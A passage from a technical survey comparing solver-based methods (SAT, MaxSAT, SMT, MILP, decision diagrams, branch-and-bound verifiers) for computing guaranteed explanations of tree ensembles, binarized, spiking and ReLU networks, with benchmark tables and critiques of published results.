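| Rules with two decimals, SAT | 129.7 rules | 93.0% | 0.02 s | 0.18 s |
| Rules with one decimal, SAT | 129.7 rules | 92.3% | 0.01 s | 0.04 s |

On some datasets, accuracy fell by more than the average. On the sonar data, test accuracy was 85.7% for the boosted trees, 83.3% for the rules and 78.6% for the rules rounded to one decimal. The test set has only about 42 examples, so the first drop is one example and the second is two. On the ecoli data, the rules were more accurate than the trees (90.9% against 84.8%), but the rule ensemble was also larger. For most tabular models, the exact rule ensemble is already fast enough that rounding has little practical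 benefit.

On MNIST, the rule ensembles have more rules (14,823 to 19,827) than the boosted trees have paths (10,145 to 14,587). Replacing trees with rules also does little to speed up MaxSAT, which took 2,268 to 5,209 seconds on average. The large speedups come from using SAT on rounded scores, which Hu and colleagues also tested on boosted trees.

| MNIST model | Method | Accuracy of the model explained | Average time | Slowest run |
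|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 rules per class, up to 6 conditions | MaxSAT, exact scores | 95.6% | 4,262 s | 5,837 s |
| The same rules | SAT, two decimals | 95.6% | 568 s | 1,459 s |
| The same rules | SAT, one decimal | 93.3% | 26 s | 30 s |
| 20 boosted trees per class, depth 6 | SAT, one decimal | 95.7% | 39 s | 264 s |
| 70 boosted trees per class, depth 4 | SAT, one decimal | 96.7% | 70 s | 992 s |

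All 100 runs finished in every row. The boosted trees with one decimal balance speed and accuracy better than the rule ensembles, which Hu and colleagues present as the more scalable option. The model with 20 trees per class is as accurate as the rules with two decimals and about 15 times faster to explain. With one decimal, the rules are slightly faster than the trees but lose 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the rules with at most four conditions lose almost five points. Boomer spreads each class's total over 1,500 rules, so many scores are probably so small that rounding removes or distorts them.

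Rule ensembles have two advantages over boosted trees on MNIST. With one decimal, their running times are much more predictable, and no run for any of the six rule ensembles took longer than 95 seconds. With two decimals, between 91 and 100 runs finished for each rule ensemble, while most runs for the boosted trees timed out. So rule ensembles are the better choice for a user who needs the second decimal and can accept about 95% accuracy.

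Hu and colleagues' small example of a rule ensemble wrongly states that a petal length of 1.4 is enough to guarantee setosa. At that length, their printed scores give setosa −0.31356 + 0.38446 = 0.07090. But if the petal width is above 1.75, two rules add 0.38542 and 0.27310 to virginica's score, which becomes −0.38136 + 0.65852 = 0.27716. This is higher than setosa's score, so the correct explanation for the flower also needs petal width. The constraints printed for this example also leave out their constants, and as written they would hold for every input. The mistakes may be confined to the example, but the paper does not report a separate check of the program's explanations.

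A rule ensemble also cannot explain the decisions of a tree ensemble that is already in use. If a bank trained a rule ensemble on the same loan data, it would get correct explanations of the new model's decisions, but the old model could have rejected an applicant for different reasons. To give that applicant a guaranteed explanation, the bank would still have to analyze the original trees with their exact scores.

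## Binarized networks: clauses, decision diagrams or SMT

A binarized network computes a sum at every neuron, whereas a tree ensemble sums its votes or scores only once, at the end. The weights and the values passed between neurons are all −1 or +1, so each sum amounts to a count, which propositional logic can express exactly. There are several ways to encode these counts, and explanations for the same small networks have taken minutes with some encodings and hours with others.

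### One neuron with five inputs

Take a neuron whose inputs x₁ to x₅ are each −1 or +1, with weights +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1 and a bias of 0.4. It outputs +1 if

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − x₅ + 0.4 ≥ 0,

and −1 otherwise. An input with the same sign as its weight adds 1 to the sum, and any other input subtracts 1. If a of the five inputs match their weights, the condition becomes 2a − 5 + 0.4 ≥ 0, or a ≥ 2.3. Since a is a whole number, this means a ≥ 3.

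Rounding the threshold up to 3 changes no predictions, whereas rounding the leaf scores of boosted trees can. Most binarized networks also rescale each sum with learned real numbers before taking its sign, a step called batch normalization. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this step only moves the threshold and, if the scaling factor is negative, reverses the inequality. The output layer compares the sums of two classes at a time, and each comparison also reduces to a count.

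To write the neuron in Boolean form, let "true" stand for +1 and let y be the output. The five literals ℓ₁ to ℓ₅ are x₁, x₂, not x₃, x₄ and not x₅, and y is true exactly when at least three of these literals are true. This is a cardinality constraint, like the vote count in a random forest, except that the solver must also determine whether it holds.

The direct way to turn the constraint into clauses lists groups of three literals. If y is true, at most two literals are false, so every group of three contains a true one:

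not y, or ℓ₁, or ℓ₂, or ℓ₃.

There are ten such groups, so this takes ten clauses. If y is false, every group of three contains a false literal, which takes another ten clauses, for 20 in total.

The number of groups grows rapidly as inputs are added, so Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter instead. Each of its variables r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. That is the case if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if both ℓᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1) are true. The last variable, r(5, 3), must equal y. For the example, the counter needs 15 extra variables and 50 clauses: 4 for the first literal, 44 for the other four, and 2 to make r(5, 3) equal y.

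| Inputs | Threshold | Clauses, listing groups | Clauses, sequential counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 352,716 | 754 |
| 784 | 392 | about 6 × 10²³⁴ | 1,227,356 |

The counter is longer for five inputs but far shorter for 20. It still needs over a million clauses for one neuron that takes a whole MNIST image as input. Other encodings, such as the cardinality networks that Izza and Marques-Silva use for random forests, grow more slowly.

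### SAT on a whole network

Narodytska and colleagues built their encoding for verification. They trained a network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, which classified 95.7% of MNIST test images correctly. For each of 200 images, they asked whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level could change the prediction. The SAT solver Glucose solved 180 queries within the 300-second limit, in 77 seconds on average. An integer-programming solver solved 130.

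Each of these runs is a single query, but an explanation over 784 pixels needs up to 784 queries, which would take about 17 hours at 77 seconds each. This estimate is rough because an explanation query fixes some pixels and lets the others take any value.

Freeing pixels also makes the formula larger. The formulas averaged about 5 million clauses, although the first hidden layer alone would need about 245 million at the rate in the table. This is probably because the network first converts each pixel to black or white, and most pixels keep the same value after a change of one grey level, so the solver can treat them as constants. In a whole-space explanation, each pixel the deletion algorithm frees reduces that saving.

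More recent work suggests that the clauses are a bigger obstacle than the SAT solver's search. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests three forms of the same 125 robustness queries, with a limit of 500 seconds for each. None of the queries has a counterexample, so a solver can answer them only by proving that none exists.

| Form of each neuron | Solver | Queries solved | Queries with a checked proof |
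|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean constraint | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Native neuron constraint | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN is a SAT solver that Yang and colleagues extended to handle each neuron as a single constraint. For each neuron, it tracks how many literals are true and how many are undecided. In the five-input example, if y is true and two literals are false, the solver sets the other three to true. If three are false, there is a contradiction, and the solver generates the clause that was violated, such as "not y, or ℓ₁, or ℓ₂, or ℓ₃", which is one of the 20 clauses in the direct encoding. It generates these clauses only as they are needed during the search, so a neuron with 784 inputs does not greatly enlarge the formula.

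During development, the proofs also exposed a bug in the solver's handling of neuron constraints that ordinary testing had not revealed. Nobody appears to have published explanation times with this solver, although the deletion algorithm could use it unchanged.

### Compiling the network into a decision diagram

The opposite approach is to do the difficult computation once, by building a binary decision diagram. This is a graph in which each node tests one input and has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. Following the edges that match the input values leads to the prediction. Parts that would behave identically share the same nodes.

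Once the diagram is built, finding an explanation doesn't require a solver. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program follows only the edges that agree with those features and looks for a path to a different class. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, so the deletion algorithm is fast when the diagram is small.

A single neuron has a small diagram. The five-input neuron needs nine nodes, because the diagram only has to track how many literals have been true so far. A neuron with n inputs and threshold k needs k × (n − k + 1) nodes, or about 154,000 for 784 inputs and a threshold of 392. Combining neurons is harder, because a diagram for a whole layer has to track a separate count for every neuron, and the number of possible combinations of counts can multiply with each neuron added.

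In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured this growth on MNIST images shrunk and converted to black and white. They allowed eight hours per network on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

| Input pixels | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Time to compile for all inputs | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.1% | 28 s | 17,636 |
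| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 10,925 s | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | over 8 hours | none |

None of the networks that compiled is a usable classifier, since guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time. The first three are also small enough to analyze without a diagram, because sixteen black-or-white pixels allow only 65,536 images, which a program could list.

Larger networks compile only if most pixels stay fixed. With 25 free pixels, Zhang and colleagues compiled all eight of their larger networks. With 30, two networks that take 100 pixels as input ran out of memory on all ten test images, while two that take all 784 pixels compiled in 41 and 847 seconds. The networks that failed have 100 neurons in their first hidden layer, and the two that compiled have 30 and 50. Zhang and colleagues identify the number of neurons per layer as the likely main factor.

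They demonstrate explanations on one of the 784-pixel networks, which is 87.0% accurate. Only the 28 pixels in the top row can vary, so the guarantee covers only images that share the other 756 pixels. This restriction also removes much of the benefit of compiling, because an image that differs elsewhere needs a new diagram.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled a network for its whole input space. The network distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 black-and-white images with 98.7% accuracy. Its weights are real numbers, but each neuron outputs 0 or 1, so the network is still a Boolean function. They used a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the decision diagram, and the result had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. They don't report the compile time.

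The diagram probably stayed so small because of the network's architecture. The network applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image and one 2 × 2 filter to the result, followed by a single output neuron. It has 59 neurons with at most nine inputs each, whereas every first-layer neuron in the networks of Zhang and colleagues takes the whole image as input.

For one image of a zero, the shortest explanation has only three white pixels. Shi and colleagues could keep those three fixed and fill in the rest of the image to look like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. The explanation is correct, and it shows how few pixels can determine the network's output.

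Real-valued weights can also make diagrams too large to build. When Shi and colleagues trained a single neuron on all 256 pixels, its diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits they kept in each weight. At five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Two digits were enough for an accuracy of 98.6%.

Some questions can be answered with a diagram but not with a single SAT query. For two networks that classify digits as 1 or 2, Shi and colleagues calculated how many pixels must change to flip the prediction, averaged over all possible images. The averages were 11.77 and 3.62, although the networks had similar accuracies of 98.2% and 96.9%. Compiling a diagram is rarely worthwhile for someone who only wants explanations of individual predictions. Shi and colleagues themselves describe SAT-based methods as inherently more scalable.

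### Spiking networks on MNIST

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) reports the most recent explanation times. A spiking network receives its input over several time steps. Each neuron adds incoming spikes to a running total, fires when the total reaches a threshold, then resets the total to zero. With a single time step, the network works like an ordinary binarized network.

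Kar and colleagues' networks have 784 input neurons, one for each MNIST pixel, and one fully connected hidden layer. Those with weights of 0 or 1 distinguish only the digits 1, 5 and 9, while those with weights of −1, 0 or 1 distinguish all ten digits. For input, they either turned each pixel into a random series of spikes over 4 to 16 steps, with brighter pixels spiking more often, or converted the image to black and white and showed it once.

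They computed abductive explanations with the deletion algorithm, using a SAT encoding and an SMT encoding. The table gives the average time per explanation. The times are not broken down by the two kinds of input, so each accuracy is given as a range covering both.

| Digits | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | SAT | SMT | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 8 | 93.4–95.3% | 11.13 h | 192 s | 98 |
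| 1, 5, 9 | 16 | 91.7–94.6% | 5.84 h | 483 s | 214 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 32 | 93.6–94.3% | 10.7 h | 491 s | 164 |
| All ten | 32 | 85.0–91.1% | none reported | 1.0 h | 280 |
| All ten | 64 | 86.1–92.0% | none reported | 0.78 h | 432 |
| All ten | 128 | 87.0–92.2% | none reported | 0.27 h | 437 |

SMT was between 44 and 209 times faster than SAT. With one query per pixel, SMT took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per query and SAT took 27 to 51 seconds.

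The times do not rise steadily with the number of neurons. SAT was slowest on the smallest network, and on the ten-digit task SMT became faster as the hidden layer grew. The larger ten-digit networks have longer explanations, so more of their queries end in a counterexample rather than a proof, which may save time. Among the three-digit networks, however, the one with the shortest explanations was the fastest with SMT. Kar and colleagues do not report how many images they averaged over or how much the times varied, so the differences between sizes could be partly due to chance.

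The algorithm is described as scalable, with a running time linear in the number of inputs, but only the number of queries is linear.

The explanations are long, containing up to 56% of all pixels. One reason may be that they guarantee the state of every output neuron at a chosen time step, including those that do not fire, rather than just the predicted digit. But the formulas treat each neuron's total from earlier steps as a given number, so the guarantee appears to cover only changes to the current step.

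Kar and colleagues prove that every pixel in an explanation is at least connected to the hidden layer. SHAP does not guarantee this. On average, 47% of the pixels it marked as relevant had no such connection, and the share was still 37% with a million samples.

Anyone reproducing the method should follow the description in the text rather than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode checks the current set of features before removing one, when it should check the set that would remain. Followed literally, it can return a set that no longer guarantees the output.

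### Why SMT won here and lost on trees

These results seem to contradict the tree-ensemble benchmarks, where MaxSAT was several times faster on average than SMT. The difference lies mostly in how Kar and colleagues wrote the SAT formula, which lists sets of inputs rather than using a counter. For each neuron, it lists every set large enough to reach the threshold and requires all the inputs in at least one of these sets to be active.

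A neuron with five inputs and a threshold of 3 has 16 sets (10 of three inputs, 5 of four and 1 of five), while one with 40 inputs and a threshold of 20 has about 619 billion. Since the SAT runs finished, either the program used a shorter formula than the printed one, or the trained neurons had few active connections or very high or low thresholds.

The SMT encoding treats each input as an integer that is 0 or 1 and states the condition directly:

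x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 3.

This takes one constraint however many inputs there are. With weights of −1, the encoding subtracts the corresponding inputs.

The tree encodings avoid listing sets, and a sequential counter would have avoided it for the spiking networks too. With one, eight neurons with 784 inputs each would need at most about 10 million clauses, fewer than the roughly 12 million in the largest formula of Narodytska and colleagues.

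The choice of solver also matters. Kar and colleagues ran both encodings in Z3, which is primarily an SMT solver, while the tree benchmarks used dedicated SAT and MaxSAT solvers for the propositional versions. The experiment therefore compares two encodings in the same solver, and does not show how a dedicated SAT solver would perform on a compact encoding.

Even with a good encoding, clauses suit binarized networks less well than forests. A majority-vote forest needs one or two counts per formula, over perhaps 100 trees. A binarized network needs one for every neuron, often over hundreds of inputs, and each count feeds into the next. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports this, since constraints that keep the counts intact beat clauses there too. The fastest program there was still a SAT solver, so the lesson for binarized networks is to avoid expanding the counts into clauses. The SMT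 encoding is the easiest to write for a first attempt. For anything larger, a pseudo-Boolean or native solver looks more promising, although its speed on explanation queries is untested.

Networks with several bits per weight raise a similar problem, because their neurons compute weighted sums. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes an SMT encoding for such quantized networks that represents numbers as fixed-length bit strings. Negative numbers slowed the solver, Bitwuzla, significantly. It ran faster on an arithmetically equivalent encoding that separates the positive weights from the negative ones, so that each sum needs only one subtraction. This is also verification work, and explanation times for quantized networks with more than three weight values seem to be missing from the literature of 2024 to 2026.

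Binarized networks are currently a poor choice for fast formal explanations on MNIST. The best ten-digit network of Kar and colleagues reached 92.2% accuracy, and explanations for networks of its size took 16 minutes on average. Hu and colleagues' model with 20 boosted trees per class, rounded to one decimal, was more accurate and about 25 times faster to explain, although the machines and input coding differed.

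## Small ReLU networks explained with SMT and MILP solvers

Counting works for binarized networks because their weights and activations take only two values. ReLU networks use real numbers, so their encodings need a solver that handles arithmetic, either SMT or MILP. These solvers handle the linear weighted sums well. Each unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero, and most of the computation comes from splitting on these two cases.

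### One binary variable per unit

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The network predicts class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 3) gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, so the network predicts class 1.

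The MILP encoding of h₂ writes the sum as a positive part h₂ minus a negative part s. A binary variable z forces one of the two to be zero:

x₂ − x₁ − x₃ = h₂ − s,
0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 4(1 − z),
0 ≤ s ≤ 8z.

The constants 4 and 8 come from the bounds on the sum, which ranges from −8 to 4. If z = 1, then h₂ = 0 and the sum is −s. If z = 0, then s = 0 and h₂ equals the sum. For the input (1, 1, 3), the sum is −3, so z = 1, s = 3 and h₂ = 0. The other unit needs no binary variable, because 2x₁ + x₃ is never negative.

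A MILP solver starts by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear problem that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. If it has a solution with a fractional z, that solution may not match any real input, so the solver branches by trying z = 0 and z = 1 separately.

Suppose a query fixes x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 and leaves x₂ free. The sum is then x₂ − 4, which is never positive, so h₂ stays at 0 and the class cannot change. Whether the solver can prove this without branching depends on the bounds in the encoding.

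| Bounds on the sum | Largest h₂ in the relaxed problem | Largest value of 4h₂ − h₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0, recomputed for this query | 0 | −5 | Proved at once |
| −8 to 4, valid for all inputs | 2.67 | 5.67 | Must branch |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 500 | 1,995 | Must branch |

One branching step settles this query, since h₂ is 0 in both cases. With n undecided units, there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about a million for 20 units and 10¹⁵ for 50. A solver rarely has to visit them all, because when a relaxed problem has no solution, the solver can skip every combination that extends it. Tight bounds let it skip combinations early. With loose bounds, a single unit that the solver has not yet branched on can allow a false counterexample, so the solver has to branch on nearly all the units. An overestimated output also widens the bounds in the next layer.

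Queries tend to get harder as the deletion algorithm frees more features. If only one feature is free, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at most once as that feature moves through its range. A single hidden layer of 20 units then has at most 21 combinations of active and inactive units, rather than about a million, and each further free feature allows more.

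Ignatiev and colleagues use indicator constraints such as "if z = 1, then h₂ ≤ 0", which MILP solvers accept directly. The user doesn't have to compute the bounds and write them explicitly, but the solver still needs good bounds to prune the search. The SMT encoding is even shorter, with one if-then-else expression per unit.

### The first benchmark: up to 20 hidden units

Ignatiev and colleagues posted the first benchmark in 2018 and published it in 2019. It covers 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. Each network has one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and is at least 92% accurate. The time limit was 1,800 seconds for explaining all the rows of a dataset on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The MILP solver was CPLEX, and the SMT solver was Yices2, the best of the four SMT solvers they tried.

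The table gives the average time per explanation for six of the datasets, with the slowest in brackets. "Unfinished" means some rows had no explanation when time ran out.

| Dataset | Features | SMT | MILP | Smallest explanation, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backache | 32 | 5.08 s (22.21 s) | 0.85 s (2.75 s) | Unfinished |
| cleve | 13 | 3.32 s (60.74 s) | 0.32 s (0.60 s) | 5.14 s (39.06 s) |
| cleveland | 13 | Unfinished | 0.34 s (1.02 s) | 2.03 s (12.25 s) |
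| glass2 | 9 | 0.47 s (1.42 s) | 0.15 s (0.38 s) | 0.74 s (2.21 s) |
| hepatitis | 19 | 0.07 s (0.26 s) | 0.06 s (0.20 s) | 2.89 s (22.23 s) |
| voting | 16 | 0.04 s (0.10 s) | 0.13 s (0.37 s) | 0.25 s (1.77 s) |

MILP took less than a second on average on all 12 datasets, and none of its explanations took longer than 2.75 seconds. SMT had the lower average on two datasets, voting and heart-statlog, so Ignatiev and colleagues' statement that MILP consistently outperformed SMT is slightly too strong. MILP's advantage is clearest on the hard cases, where SMT sometimes needed 20 seconds or more.

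Smallest explanations took much longer to compute than subset-minimal ones and were only a little shorter. MILP finished 9 of the 12 datasets and SMT finished 7. On the hepatitis dataset, a smallest explanation took 48 times as long as a subset-minimal one and had 9.4 features on average, compared with 11.4. Across the nine datasets that MILP finished, the smallest explanations contained 53% of the features and the subset-minimal ones 58%.

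Ignatiev and colleagues also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 1 and 3. An abductive explanation took 52.86 seconds on average with MILP. None of the SMT solvers produced one within an hour, and neither SMT nor MILP found a smallest explanation within that limit. At one query per pixel, the MILP time works out to about 67 milliseconds per query, compared with 27 for the backache data, so most of the extra time comes from MNIST having 784 features where the backache data has 32.

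The MNIST explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. The algorithm tried to free pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it tended to keep the bottom of the image, wherever the digit was. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave explanations that look more reasonable to a person but are no more correct.

### 24 hidden units on 21 datasets

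In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues reported new times for small ReLU networks in their work on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation lists features to change, with their new values, and features to keep, which together guarantee a different class whatever values the remaining features take. In their three-feature example, the class is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), one counterfactual explanation is "change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1", which guarantees class 1 for any x₃.

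The method first finds a contrastive explanation, along with an input that differs from the original only in that explanation's features and gets another class. It then computes an abductive explanation for the new input. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that some abductive explanation of the new input contains all the changed features, so the second stage tests only the other features.

The benchmark uses 21 networks, each trained on a different tabular dataset, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The networks have 7 to 60 inputs, 2 to 11 classes and 273 to 1,121 parameters. The MILP solver Gurobi computed all 3,755 counterfactual explanations on a single thread of a laptop.

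| Explanation | Mean time | Median time | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.064 s | 0.033 s | 2.1 |
| Abductive | 0.238 s | 0.075 s | 19.7 |
| Counterfactual | 0.310 s | 0.076 s | 22.6 (2.1 changed, 20.6 kept) |

The slowest counterfactual explanation took 27.7 seconds, about 90 times the mean. Queries took about 2.3 milliseconds each in the first stage and about 10 milliseconds in the second, probably because more of the second-stage queries end in a proof that no counterexample exists.

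The guarantee covers each feature's whole range, which Ignatiev and colleagues scaled to 0–1, not just a small region around the input. However, a rival class counts as the winner only if its score is at least 0.0001 higher, so a proof does not rule out inputs on which the rival wins by less. This margin protects against rounding errors in the MILP solver, and an SMT solver that uses exact fractions does not need it.

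Many of these explanations apply to little beyond the single input they describe. On average, only 17.4% of the features were free to vary, and 21.8% of the counterfactual explanations left no feature free. The share with no free feature was 71% on the shuttle and twonorm datasets. This is partly because the solver often returns an input that barely crosses into the other class. One more MILP call can move that input further from the boundary by adjusting only the features already changed. This took 4 milliseconds on average, raised the share of free features to 22.2% and halved the share of explanations with none.

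Networks this small can still be useful, with test accuracy averaging 92.6% over the 21 datasets, compared with 93.3% for boosted trees. For tabular problems of this kind, MILP is fast enough to explain individual predictions on request. But the largest network has only four more hidden units than the largest in the 2019 benchmark, so the newer times do not show how large a network the method can handle.

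### Reading a general condition off one proof

The deletion algorithm makes at least one query per feature. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) make only one. They fix every input at its original value and have an SMT solver prove that the class cannot change. This is obviously true, but the proof usually uses less information than the exact input values, and Craig interpolation extracts the information it uses.

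Let formula A fix the input values, and let formula B encode the network with a different output class. Since A and B contradict each other, there is an interpolant, a condition that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that appear in both. Every input that meets this condition gets the original class, because an input with a different class would satisfy B, which the condition contradicts.

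In the small network above, class 2 requires h₂ to be positive, so x₁ + x₃ − x₂ must be below 0. For the input (1, 1, 3), this expression equals 3. A strong interpolant uses the input's value as the bound, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3. A weak one includes only what is needed for the contradiction, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 0. Another proof could use the upper bound x₂ ≤ 4 to derive x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. All three are valid explanations, but they cover very different shares of the input space.

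| Condition that guarantees class 1 | Share of the input space |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 (abductive explanation) | 0%, a line |
| x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3 | 32% |
| x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
| x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 83% |
| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ (every input in class 1) | 91% |

An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values, so the region it covers has zero volume unless it fixes no features. An interpolant can express a relation between features, such as a combination of age and cholesterol that indicates a high risk of heart attack. But it is not guaranteed to be minimal and can be much harder to read.

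Labbaf and colleagues tested five interpolation algorithms with the solver OpenSMT2 on a 32-core server. The strongest algorithm was useless because it returned the original input unchanged. The table gives results for the three of intermediate strength.

| Data | Inputs | Hidden layers | Average time | Inequalities in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 s | 51 |
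| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 0.30–0.34 s | 46 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 200 | 10.1–10.4 s | 209 |

The number of inequalities is almost exactly the number of hidden units plus the number of rival classes: 50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9. This suggests that the proof uses one inequality per ReLU to keep it in its current case, active or inactive, and one per rival class to keep its score below that of the predicted class. If so, the explanation covers at most the region in which no ReLU switches, where the network is a single linear function. This would also explain the speed, because when every input is fixed, each ReLU has only one possible case, and the solver avoids the doubling of cases that makes abductive explanations slow.

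On the heart data, an abductive explanation took 13 queries and 0.08 seconds and fixed about eight features, which is easier to read than 51 inequalities. Labbaf and colleagues could shorten the interpolants by removing every inequality that the guarantee does not need, but this brings back the hard search. It took 8 to 17 seconds per input on the heart data, where it left about four to six inequalities, and it did not finish within the two-hour limit per dataset on the obesity and MNIST data.

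### Image size and depth

Labbaf and colleagues compared interpolation with VeriX, a tool that makes one verifier query per feature. They kept two hidden layers of 50 units (100 ReLUs in total) and resized MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, which raised the number of features, and so of VeriX queries, from 100 to 2,500. VeriX's running time rose steeply, while interpolation's stayed fairly stable.

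Depth had the opposite effect. As the networks grew from one to four hidden layers of 50 units, VeriX slowed moderately and interpolation slowed much more. Labbaf and colleagues attribute the larger slowdown to their general-purpose solver, which has no optimizations for neural networks. Only the growth rates are compared, because the two tools produce different kinds of explanation.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, addresses the problem with depth. Its method has the solver go through the network layer by layer, first trying the case each unit is in for the original input. Each layer's values determine the next, so this order avoids many wrong guesses. It made the solver faster by orders of magnitude without affecting the guarantee.

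Their second technique fixes some units in their original case and adds the matching conditions to the explanation. In the small network, keeping h₂ at zero adds the condition x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 0. The guarantee still holds for the original network, but the explanation excludes every input that would switch a fixed unit. Fixing all the units removes all branching within the network, but the explanation may then cover only a tiny region. As a compromise, Kolárik and colleagues search for a similar input with a different class and fix every unit except those that switch between the two inputs.

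They used these techniques to explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. Their benchmarks include colour images of traffic signs with 3,072 inputs and 43 classes. They report that their method is substantially faster than both VeriX and the 2025 interpolation method, especially on deep networks. The explanations remain large and complex, so a user would need a further step, such as a visualization, to understand them.

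### The largest network explained over its whole domain

For subset-minimal abductive explanations, the largest network in these benchmarks by parameter count is still the 2019 MNIST digit-pair classifier, which has 784 inputs, 20 hidden units and about 15,700 parameters. The heart-attack network of Labbaf and colleagues has more ReLUs (50) but only 13 inputs and about 800 parameters.

If guaranteed conditions count even when they aren't minimal, the benchmarks include their ten-digit MNIST network, which has 200 hidden units and 159,010 parameters and is about ten times larger than the 2019 network. The 2026 follow-up uses a deeper network. These results don't show that the deletion algorithm would finish on such networks, because it has to free pixels and then rule out every combination of cases that the free pixels allow.

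## Larger ReLU networks explained with dedicated verifiers

General-purpose SMT and MILP solvers have produced subset-minimal explanations only for networks with at most a few dozen ReLUs. Researchers have explained much larger networks, with up to about 230,000 ReLUs, by letting each freed feature vary only within a perturbation radius instead of over its whole range, and by replacing the general-purpose solver with a dedicated verifier.

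### What the radius changes

A smaller region makes the query easier for the three-input network from the previous section. Over the whole domain, the sum inside its second unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), ranges from −8 to 4, so a solver has to consider both the case where the unit is active and the case where it outputs zero. If each input stays within 1 of its original value in (1, 1, 3), the sum ranges only from −6 to 0. The unit then always outputs zero, and the solver can show without a case split that the network predicts class 1.

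The smaller region also changes the explanation. Over the whole domain, two of the three features have to stay fixed to guarantee class 1, but within a radius of 1, none does. An empty explanation means that no change within the radius can alter the prediction, so a user who wants to know which features matter has to choose a larger radius. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) shows this with an MNIST image of a zero. At a radius of 1% of the brightness range, every pixel was irrelevant, and as the radius grew from 5% to 100%, fewer and fewer pixels were irrelevant.

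The radii in the benchmarks can be very small. Wu and colleagues use 5% for MNIST, which is about 13 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and 0.5% for photographs of traffic signs, which is just over one level. Their traffic-sign explanations contain 357 pixels on average, and the guarantee holds only while every other pixel stays within about one level of its original value.

Wu and colleagues tested explanations from Anchor, an informal tool, by replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images, and the prediction stayed the same through 1,000 replacements for only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee covers changes of at most 5% per pixel, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping the same prediction when the rest of the image is replaced.

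Published averages also leave out images that are already robust at the chosen radius, and the share of such images depends on how the network was trained. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 4% of correctly classified MNIST images were robust at a radius of 5% for an ordinary network, compared with 52.3% for a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors).

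### One query by branch and bound

To test whether it can free a feature, the verifier looks at the predicted class's lead over each rival. The feature can go if every lead stays positive throughout the region. Modern verifiers decide this by branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample with a fast attack that follows the network's gradients. If the attack finds one, the query is over and the feature stays in the explanation.
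2. Compute a lower bound on the lead. If it is positive, the region contains no counterexample.
3. If the bound is zero or negative, pick a ReLU with undecided sign and split the problem in two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
4. Treat each part in the same way, until no part is left or time runs out.

The bounds come from bound propagation, which goes through the network layer by layer and encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. Suppose that one pixel is free, that x is its change, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and that

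a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.2), lead = 0.3 + a − b.

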